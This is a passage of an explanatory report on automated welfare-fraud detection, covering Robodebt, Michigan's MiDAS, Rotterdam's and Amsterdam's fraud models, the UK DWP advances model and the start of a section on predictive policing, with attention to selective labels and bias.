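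Some repayments were seized tax refunds, which required no decision by the person, so a repayment was not necessarily an admission that the debt was real. The Commission had no doubt that some people paid money they did not owe because they were practically or psychologically unable to disprove the debt. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

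By the Commission's count, the government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment on the latest compensation, gives slightly higher figures. It states that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each, and recovered about $751 million of it.

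These figures are for unlawful debts, but some of the 433,000 people had in fact been overpaid, because fluctuating pay was hard to declare correctly. The amount they had been overpaid often differed from the one in the letter. The debts were unlawful because the government had no right to demand money based on an average alone, even if a proper investigation might have found an overpayment.

### Debts and savings as proof

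Human Services announced that about 80% of the initial letters sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called this a 20% error rate, while the department denied that the letters had an error rate at all. Both sides treated the figure as more reliable than it was, because most of the debts were calculated by averaging income. A letter sent to an old address counted among the 80% if nobody replied.

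In February 2017 the department changed the procedure and for some months suspended averaging in reviews that people had not started or finished. After that, about 52% of the people who received a letter ended up with a debt, down from 80%. The department was also reviewing different people by then, so the change in procedure may not explain the whole drop. Still, if the 80% had measured how many people were really overpaid, it should not have fallen so far when the department changed how it handled replies.

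Projected savings also supported the scheme. In the 2015 budget, the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly from 866,857 reviews under what became Robodebt. According to the Commission, officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of old mismatches must hide a corresponding amount of debt. But staff had already reviewed the most promising 20,000 or so files for each year and had probably found most of the money. The forecast is an example of the selective labels problem. Officers had picked the reviewed files for their large mismatches, so the results were a poor guide to the files they had left alone.

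Once the savings were in the budget, officials were under pressure to deliver them. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, praised the scheme as "a major contribution" to the government's savings goals for fraud and non-compliance. The Commission found that Tudge knew fraud made up very little of this but did nothing to correct the contrary impression. In 2019 another minister, Stuart Robert, defended the debts in interviews by citing accuracy figures that the Commission believed he knew could not be right. Robert told the Commission that cabinet solidarity obliged ministers to defend government programmes.

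After several expansions, the scheme was forecast to save $4.772 billion by 2022, but the Commission estimated that it saved $406 million and cost $971 million. The government had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and it had to hire many temporary staff because the website could not handle the reviews. Although each averaged debt looked correct in the person's file, the accounts as a whole showed a problem, which took years to become clear.

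### Legal warnings and unpublished rulings

The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that a debt calculated this way might not comply with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why a change in the law was no longer considered necessary.

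People with a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace an official's decision with its own. Between 2016 and 2022, its members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-tier decisions and accepted averaging in about 114, according to a federal judge's speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). The people who appealed were not a random sample, so this four-fifths share may not apply to all Robodebts. Appealing took confidence and some understanding of a calculation that the debt notices did not explain. But several hundred adverse decisions by independent reviewers were a clear sign that the department should have stopped.

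Hardly anyone outside the department knew of the tribunal's rulings, because it held first-tier hearings in private, usually with only the claimant present, and did not publish the decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. He ordered the department to recalculate the claimant's debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had the power to obtain. Carney had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to answer specific legal questions, but it sent only a written submission, which left two of the questions unanswered.

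The department's lawyers found no error in the ruling and did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions. In a similar case in May 2018, an official advised against appealing because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The department corrected individual debts when the tribunal told it to, but kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not mention the adverse rulings in later cases, and justified ignoring them by pointing out that some tribunal members had accepted averaging.

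Australian claimants often won their appeals, but each win corrected only one file. In the Netherlands, appeals had made bad records look sound, because the highest administrative court had for years upheld the strict rule behind many of the "incorrect" verdicts. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*. The new tribunal must publish decisions that its president considers significant for law or policy. The president can also refer important cases to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account. Kyrou believes that these rules would have exposed the problem by March 2017, but concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by settling the case.

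### What the Ombudsman missed

By January 2017 newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had opened an inquiry. In a report published that April, the Ombudsman described many technical faults and poor communication, but also concluded that the debts the system raised were accurate given the information available to it.

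This conclusion shows only that the software followed its rules. In Owen's case, the software had only a figure of $26,000 for the financial year, and it would have averaged that correctly. To find out whether the debt was accurate, the Ombudsman would have had to compare it with what Owen earned in the fortnights when he received benefit. The report also did not question whether the law allowed averaging.

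Officials made it harder for the Ombudsman to examine whether income averaging was lawful. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice and sent the Ombudsman a new opinion, written during the inquiry, that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman's staff asked again, the department provided the 2014 advice but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let people correct their income figures. The plan had allowed this from the beginning. The Commission found that officials had set out to mislead the Ombudsman. Human Services officials also regarded the contents of the Ombudsman's report as negotiable, and the Commission saw no evidence that anyone in the Ombudsman's office had corrected them. It criticised successive Ombudsmen for hesitating to use their powers to investigate and report.

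For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman returned to the legal question in a section of a follow-up report, but removed that section in March 2019 after the secretary of Human Services, Renée Leon, wrote that there was no legal uncertainty. A private law firm had already advised Social Services in August 2018 that averaging was unlawful. The department paid for the advice but never asked for a final version.

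### How the scheme ended

In 2019, two claimants challenged their debts in the Federal Court, where the government could not rely on unpublished rulings. Madeleine Masterton filed her case in February. The government's solicitors advised that averaging could not establish a debt for someone without a steady income. Human Services then recalculated Masterton's debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping the case would end before a judge ruled on averaging.

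Deanna Amato filed a second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, confirmed that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings over the exact period. The responsible minister learned of this opinion five weeks later. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, and later that month it settled with Amato. The court declared that averaged tax data was not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that a debt existed. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

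### Refunds and two settlements

On the day of the government's announcement, lawyers began a class action on behalf of people with averaged debts. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself, and the government agreed to the refunds and cancellations. The parties then settled the rest of the case for $112 million, including legal costs, and the court approved the settlement in June 2021. The money was meant as interest on the sums the government had wrongly held, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

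The Royal Commission uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the class action used them to seek an appeal, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. The parties reached a new agreement in 2025, and on 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the old settlement and approved one worth up to $548.5 million. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, less $35 million for the company that financed the appeal, and the rest pays legal and administrative costs. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance, which is the deliberate or reckless abuse of public office. In approving the settlement, Beach considered the case for misfeasance stronger from 2017 onwards, when the problems were well known.

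Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses.

| Claimant's situation | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| Debt based wholly on averaging, and the government recovered some or all of it | $1,750 |
| Debt later recalculated, and smaller than the sum recovered | $1,750 |
| Debt based partly or wholly on averaging, but the government recovered none of it | $1,000, with proof of loss |
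| Debt later recalculated, and at least as large as the sum recovered | $1,000, with proof of loss |
| Debt based on income details that the person supplied after a Robodebt letter | None |
| Psychiatric illness after the death of a close relation, to which a Robodebt contributed | None, individual assessment only |

Claimants who are individually assessed can receive up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness, plus other sums for financial loss and distress. As of October 2026, the administrators expected to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

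Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for the new settlement. That is fewer than a third of those with unlawful debts, although not all people with such debts would have qualified. Anyone who did not register by May 2026 receives nothing from it. One claimant objected that many vulnerable people would not realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it. The agency sent the notices by post, email, text message and the government's online inbox, so it may have missed some people who never saw their original debt letters.

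### Fraud by default in Michigan

The US state of Michigan had already run a similar scheme between October 2013 and August 2015, but used its software to accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared what unemployed people had told the state's unemployment agency with what employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's pay over fortnights.

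When the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the benefit back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS treated silence as proof of intent rather than of income, as Robodebt did, although a mismatch between two figures is even weaker evidence of intent.

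The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. When it extended the review to 40,195 automated findings, it overturned 85%. It also overturned 44% of another 22,589 findings that involved staff, which is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. The gap between the two rates does not show how much human judgement helped, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. An overturned finding also does not mean that the person had received the right amount, since people can be overpaid by honest mistake.

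Australia has no comparable error rate because the government refunded or cancelled debts calculated by income averaging without first working out who had owed money. This spared hundreds of thousands of people another search for old payslips, but it also means nobody knows how many of them Centrelink had paid correctly.

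## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the United Kingdom

Robodebt and the Michigan software applied fixed rules to people whose figures did not match. Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) instead trained models on the results of past checks, as the Dutch tax authority had done. Staff usually have a reason for checking a claim, so these models also face the selective labels problem and may learn whom the agency used to suspect rather than who breaks the rules.

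Rotterdam offers the clearest view of these welfare fraud models. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the investigative newsroom sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam would share its algorithm's code.

### From a caseworker's note to a score

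Rotterdam's welfare fraud model gave each of the city's about 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1 from 2017 until the city put the model on hold in 2021. The city usually investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some only had to hand over bank statements or proof of address, while others received home visits from investigators who reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

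The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which combined 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each answer determines the next question, and the series ends in a value for that person. The software builds the trees one after another, each correcting errors of the earlier ones, and turns the combined values into a score. Because men and women can follow different branches, the same fact may raise one person's score and lower another's.

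Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, from age and neighbourhood to the number of times someone had emailed the city. Fifty-four of them came from caseworkers' personal judgements, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article produced with Lighthouse Reports and republished by the Pulitzer Center. In the article's example, a caseworker notes that a fictional single mother's clothes, make-up or hair are unsuitable for a job application.

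The software could not read such remarks. It stored any entry in the comment field as 1 and an empty field as 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would be used to calculate a fraud score. Caseworkers wrote fewer comments about people who spoke little Dutch on matters such as attitude, and Lighthouse Reports found that the missing comments slightly raised the score of an invented migrant whom its reporters used as a test case.

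The reporters also calculated how far each fact would move a person up the city's list, where number 30,000 was the riskiest person and anyone above 27,000 might face an investigation. An average 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th. Changing the profile's sex to female added 4,542 places, two children added 2,134, the end of a long relationship added 3,267 and trouble paying bills added 1,959. The result was Sara's profile, which ranked at about 28,700. For the invented migrant, a caseworker's doubt that he would find a job in Rotterdam added 3,290 places, more than Sara's two children added to her rank.

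### What the journalists could and could not test

Besides the model, the reporters had its training data, which the city had accidentally sent them in the code behind a set of charts. They ran two kinds of test. One compared the scores of different groups of real people in the data, such as parents and non-parents. The other changed a single fact about the people in the data. To test parenthood, they scored two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a parent and one in which nobody was.

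Parents were 1.7 times as common among the top tenth of scores as in the data as a whole. When only parenthood changed, the figure fell to 1.09, so most of the gap came from other traits common among parents. Language had a larger effect, as the model flagged 2.22 times as many people when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. It flagged women 1.25 times as often as otherwise identical men. When the reporters combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in the top tenth as a single Dutch man.

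These results show whom the model flagged, but not whether it was wrong about them. An accurate model would also score single mothers higher if they broke the rules more often. To find out, the reporters needed the outcome of each past investigation, which the city refused to release.

Even with the outcomes, the word "fraud" would have been misleading, because the city used the same label for deliberate cheating and honest mistakes. Rotterdam says that many violations occur because recipients must immediately report small changes in income or living situation, through a process that many of them do not understand. Someone who struggles with Dutch may well make more of these mistakes. The computer scientist Julia Dressel objects that the model used such mistakes to link poor Dutch with a tendency to commit fraud.

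Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the city's performance graph for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh for a 50% improvement. Still, random checks in the city found a violation in about 21% of cases. If the city used that rate as its baseline, about 3 in 10 people flagged by the model would have had a violation, and the other 7 would have been investigated needlessly.

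### When past investigations mislead

Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women on welfare have broken a rule. The city checks 500 men at random and finds 100 violations. It checks 100 women, each after a tip from a neighbour, and finds 50 violations. The training data show violations by 20% of the men and 50% of the women. A model trained on these data will treat being a woman as a warning sign, although the difference comes entirely from the tips. Lighthouse Reports gives a similar example without numbers.

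If the city had picked the 100 women at random and checked them as thoroughly as the men, it would have found about 20 violations, the same rate as among the men. Rotterdam trained its model only on people it had investigated. If it had also included unchecked people and recorded them as honest, the data would have shown a false difference between men and women even with random, equally thorough checks.

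A model can get accurate information from checks that are far from random. If the city investigates every young man in one district, the results show the real fraud rate for that group, and the model can use them because its data include age, sex and address. Tips are different because they draw on information missing from the model's data, such as a neighbour's grudge or a van parked outside every morning. The model can only link what the tip revealed to the characteristics that were recorded.

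The same reasoning applies when a model selects the cases on which it will later be trained. It selects people by facts already in the data, so the results are fair evidence about people with those facts, as long as investigators investigate them no more thoroughly than anyone else. But if nobody checks people with low scores, the training data will never show where those scores were wrong.

### How Rotterdam chose its cases

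The training data covered 12,707 people. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that they came from a random sample, "thematic" checks of particular groups, and the model's own selections. The reporters also name anonymous tips as a source. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, declined to explain in detail how the city had selected them, so nobody outside the city government can separate the random cases from the rest.

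About half of the 12,707 people had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random checks. So a large share of the cases cannot have been random, and the scores overstated how common violations were. This alone would do little harm, because the city used the scores only to rank people, and a ranking does not change if every score is too high by the same proportion. The ranking would be distorted if the scores were inflated more for some groups than for others, as in the example of the tips.

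However the data were collected, they were almost useless for young people. Age influenced the score more than any other input, and being young raised it. But only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. If the city had investigated most of those 52 because of tips or hunches, the model would have given every young person on welfare a higher score because of those suspicions.

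Rotterdam retrained the model every year with new cases, including those the model had selected, so its scores influenced the data for later versions. The effect was limited because the city kept adding random cases and because the model selected at most a third of the people the city investigated each year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), another article from the WIRED series. Nobody has compared the yearly versions to see whether groups the model had flagged received higher scores the next time, so it is plausible but unproven that the scores were self-fulfilling.

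The model also took into account how long someone had been in financial trouble, so a suspension that pushed someone into debt could raise their next score without making them any less honest. In 2019, investigators questioned Imane, a mother of three with chronic back pain, and she lost her benefits for a month. She could pay the rent but had to borrow food from neighbours. By 2021 the model ranked her as high risk and she was under investigation again, although nobody has established whether the lost month contributed to her score.

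The city also chose people to investigate without using the model. A man whom the article calls Oran fought a fraud accusation in court for three years, cleared his name and recovered €6,000. He learned from his file that the city had picked him in a check of single men, not because of his score.

Rotterdam paused the model after the city's Court of Audit found that some of the data could produce biased results and that the city had never examined whether its algorithms did better than the methods they replaced. The city acknowledged the bias and told the reporters that it had changed the inputs four times before giving up. In 2023 the city was selecting people at random while it worked on a replacement.

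### Amsterdam's careful attempt

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check for new welfare applications. At the time, a caseworker read each application and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted the model to replace that first reading, send fewer people to investigators and find more errors among them. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

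The city's team used only 15 inputs, such as assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out age, sex and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

The Participation Council, which represents people on welfare, objected to the experiment. The city dropped some inputs in response, including age, but in March 2022 the council asked it to end the experiment altogether. By the council's figures, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it considered an algorithm disproportionate.

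The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was a matter of opinion. The label recorded that staff had thought a case deserved an investigation, which doesn't establish that the application contained an error.

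Before putting the model into use, the team tested it on the previous year's applications. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the team had removed nationality from the inputs, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

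Whether this was unfair depended on what the city counted. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
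| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but better by the last, since flags against them were more often correct. When the true rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot equalise all of these measures at once. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

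The team then changed the weight of each past case in the training data. Among cases labelled "investigation worthy", it gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the opposite for the other cases. After this correction, the model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

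### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public register of algorithms, gives April to July.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved an investigation. Its bias had also changed direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents also fared worse after the correction, an effect the city had not checked for.

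More than half of the cases the model had learned from were "investigation worthy", so the city's cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants and produced too many flags. Raising it would have solved that problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction had balanced one set of old applications, and the new ones may have been different. Chance may also have played a part, because there were fewer than 1,600 applications to divide into groups.

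Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The team had wanted another year, but its project manager, Paul de Koning, said they could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers. The city had tested their decisions for comparison and found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks the city avoided a real decision by returning to a process with its own biases. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, believes no correction could have fixed the approach, because a model that treats migrants fairly on average may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in one part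 of the city.

Berkers has the better argument about the evidence, since the caseworkers' errors were as real as the model's. But the model had also failed to reduce the number of investigations, its main purpose. The city stopped Smart Check within months and did not retrain it on its own results, so its predictions had no time to become self-fulfilling.

### The British model for advance payments

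People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover the weeks before their first payment. DWP uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. If the score is high, an employee reviews the request and decides whether to pay. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, says the model helped to more than halve the estimated fraud on advances.

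Two of DWP's precautions address the problems in Rotterdam. It mixes randomly chosen low-risk requests with the high-risk ones, so it can discover fraud that the model missed. It also does not tell employees the score or that a model sent them the request, so they have less reason to investigate some people more thoroughly than others. If an employee approves a high-risk request, the money typically arrives one day later than it otherwise would.

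DWP reports that high-risk requests were fraudulent 2.9 times as often as those in a control sample, which combined random high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This figure makes sense if DWP drew the same percentage of each group, so that the sample resembled all requests, or if it weighted the results. An unweighted sample made up of half of each, the more natural reading of the phrase, could not give a ratio above 2, because its fraud rate would be at least half that of the high-risk group even if none of the low-risk requests were fraudulent.

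DWP also compared how often the model referred different groups to an employee and how often those referrals were correct. A figure of 2 means twice as often as in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
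| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people over 65 is based on 0.1% of the data, because few people of that age can claim Universal Credit. DWP concluded that the model was not working well enough for older age groups and non-UK nationals, and promised to retrain it. DWP was satisfied with the results for couples and people with an illness, because both figures were below 1 and so were consistent in direction.

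This is a strange test. If one group's requests are fraudulent twice as often, and a model therefore refers them twice as often, its referrals should be correct about equally often for both groups. That was roughly the result for non-UK nationals, but DWP counted it as a problem. Referrals of couples were correct only a quarter as often as those of single people, which suggests that the model refers too many couples, even though DWP counted this as a good result.

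Amsterdam's chosen measure, the share of each group wrongly referred, gives a different result for nationality. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its referrals were correct about equally often for both groups, so it must have wrongly referred more than twice as large a share of non-UK nationals. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality. It closed the matter in August 2026 without further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

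All of these figures count a referral as correct if the employee refused to pay. A refusal is DWP's own decision, and the assessment does not give the number of refusals DWP later reversed. If employees refuse some genuine claimants who cannot prove their circumstances in time, and those refusals become training data, the model could be trained on mistaken outcomes that its own referrals helped produce.

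Accounts also differ on whether the training data record suspicions or findings of fraud. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP trained the model on past claimant data and "fraud referrals", which are suspicions. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* refers to past fraudulent claims, which are findings. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record that shares its title with the fairness assessment, mentions only "historic Advances outcome data". DWP withheld the description of the data and the answer on how representative they are, citing the law enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act.

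### The case for the department and the case against

In 2025–26 DWP lost an estimated £6.8 billion to fraud and £2.0 billion to claimants' mistakes, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026). An overpayment counts as fraud in these estimates if fraudulent intent is suspected and the claimant could reasonably be expected to know the rules, so the £6.8 billion is not a total of proven offences. DWP argues that it has to act, and that checking everyone would delay help for honest people. Until it had the model and other data-based checks, it made all Universal Credit claimants attend an appointment in person before they could receive an advance.

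Advances account for a small part of these losses. DWP estimates that fraud and error on them is between zero and £60 million a year, a range so wide that it is hard to say how much is left for the model to prevent. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch objects that DWP profiles about a million people a year with a biased model and went to court to keep details of its data risks secret. The group also found disparities in DWP's analyses of other models the department was piloting.

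An internal DWP analysis from February 2024 had already shown statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis, and Computer Weekly then reported the findings in *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* quotes the finding of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP then agreed to publish its analyses. In the 2025 analysis, DWP still could not assess race because too few of the high-risk claimants had answered the optional equality questions.

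The critics have shown that the model treats groups differently and that DWP is secretive, but not that the model's predictions are self-fulfilling. The random checks on low-risk cases make self-fulfilling predictions less likely than in Rotterdam. DWP could settle much of the argument by publishing how much fraud these checks found in each group.

### Reviews that are not investigations

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The government gave no numbers, answering in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

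This seems accurate as a description of procedure. The advances model sends requests to an employee who decides about a payment, and DWP does not class this as a fraud investigation. But that decision also determines whether DWP counts the request as fraudulent. Spencer was asking how often the models were right and about which people, and DWP had already published part of the answer in its fairness assessment.

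Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was running a limited live test of a model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. DWP said that staff would make all the decisions. These reviews, called Targeted Case Reviews, check whether claimants receive the right amount. They can find underpayment, overpayment or possible fraud, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. A model could therefore help start a process that ends in a fraud investigation without directly referring anyone for investigation.

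DWP has a financial reason to extend these reviews, which have saved an estimated £581 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In 2024–25 DWP overpaid 9.7% of Universal Credit spending, down from 12.4% a year earlier. If it trains the new model on the results of past reviews, the selective labels problem will recur, because DWP chose those claims for being at risk of error. It would need results from randomly chosen claims to tell whether the model finds risky claims or only the kind that staff used to pick.

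A review can also be hard on people whose claims are correct. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her account doesn't link the reviews to a model. But a model that kept choosing the same people for review could make its predictions self-fulfilling, because each review is another chance to detect an error.

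### Criminals, mistakes and lasting records

In *Code and Consequences*, the American law professor Michele Gilman (2026) argues that the problem starts with a "fraud-first presumption" in American welfare. Gilman writes that agencies set out to find fraud and treat poor people as likely cheats, although before the pandemic most supposed fraud consisted of honest mistakes or theft by others in the system, such as caseworkers. Automated systems then spread that suspicion to far more people than investigators could have visited.

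Gilman accepts that fraud is real. Estimates put the theft of US unemployment benefits during the pandemic at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of everything paid out. Organised criminals committed much of this fraud, using stolen identities and software to file claims in several states. A model trained on ordinary claimants' mistakes is unlikely to detect such a gang. If it does, it may also flag the wrong people, because criminals imitate genuine claimants. DWP similarly warns that a high rate of fraudulent requests in one group does not mean that members of the group commit more fraud.

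Gilman writes that fraud allegations have become permanent data that can lead people to lose jobs and homes years later. This could keep someone poor, and therefore dependent on benefits and exposed to further checks. It could also raise their score in a system like Rotterdam's, which counted money trouble as a risk. Gilman documents the harm but does not show that people an agency falsely accused went on to commit more fraud, which the causal route would require.

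The sociologist Mike Zajko doubts that AI is the main problem. In *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (2023), he argues that close surveillance of poor people has long produced the information that justifies more surveillance. His example is an early Dutch system that compared a household's water use with the number of people registered there. Rotterdam's checks of single men and the biases of Amsterdam's caseworkers support his view. However, Amsterdam could test Smart Check on a year of old applications before it affected anyone, which is much harder to do with a caseworker's judgement.

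Gilman wants agencies to replace the fraud-first presumption with a "support-first" approach. De Zwart similarly suggests that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A wrong flag would then lead to an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation. This model would also have selective labels, because the city has never assessed people who did not apply.

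## Predictive policing and arrest records

Police forces, like welfare investigators, find offences mainly where they look. Predictive policing uses statistical software to choose which places or people get police attention. Place-based systems forecast where crime will happen, and person-based systems rank individuals. Research on patrols has produced the clearest mathematical account of the detection route, but most of that research relies on simulations.

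### From crime records to patrol maps

PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*. It grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. The software divided a city into boxes about 500 feet across and, for each shift, listed the boxes with the highest predicted crime. It based its predictions only on the type, place and time of past crimes.

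The calculation comes from research on earthquakes. Each box has a background rate of crime, and every recorded crime raises the predicted rate for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The predicted rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of each past crime, θ sets the size of the aftershock effect and ω sets how quickly it fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, and a new burglary adds 0.03 that halves every week. The predicted rate jumps to 0.05, falls to 0.035 after a week and is close to 0.02 again after two months.

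*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an explanation of why this kind of prediction works better for earthquakes: "you have seismographs everywhere". Because patrols cover only some places, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, separate discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. A burglary victim can call the police from any street, but officers rarely learn about drugs in someone's pocket unless they search that person.

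Victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers at the scene report about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). So for crime in general, patrols directly produce only a small part of the record. Self-fulfilling predictions are much more likely for drug possession, which has no victim to report it.

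### Drug crime in Oakland

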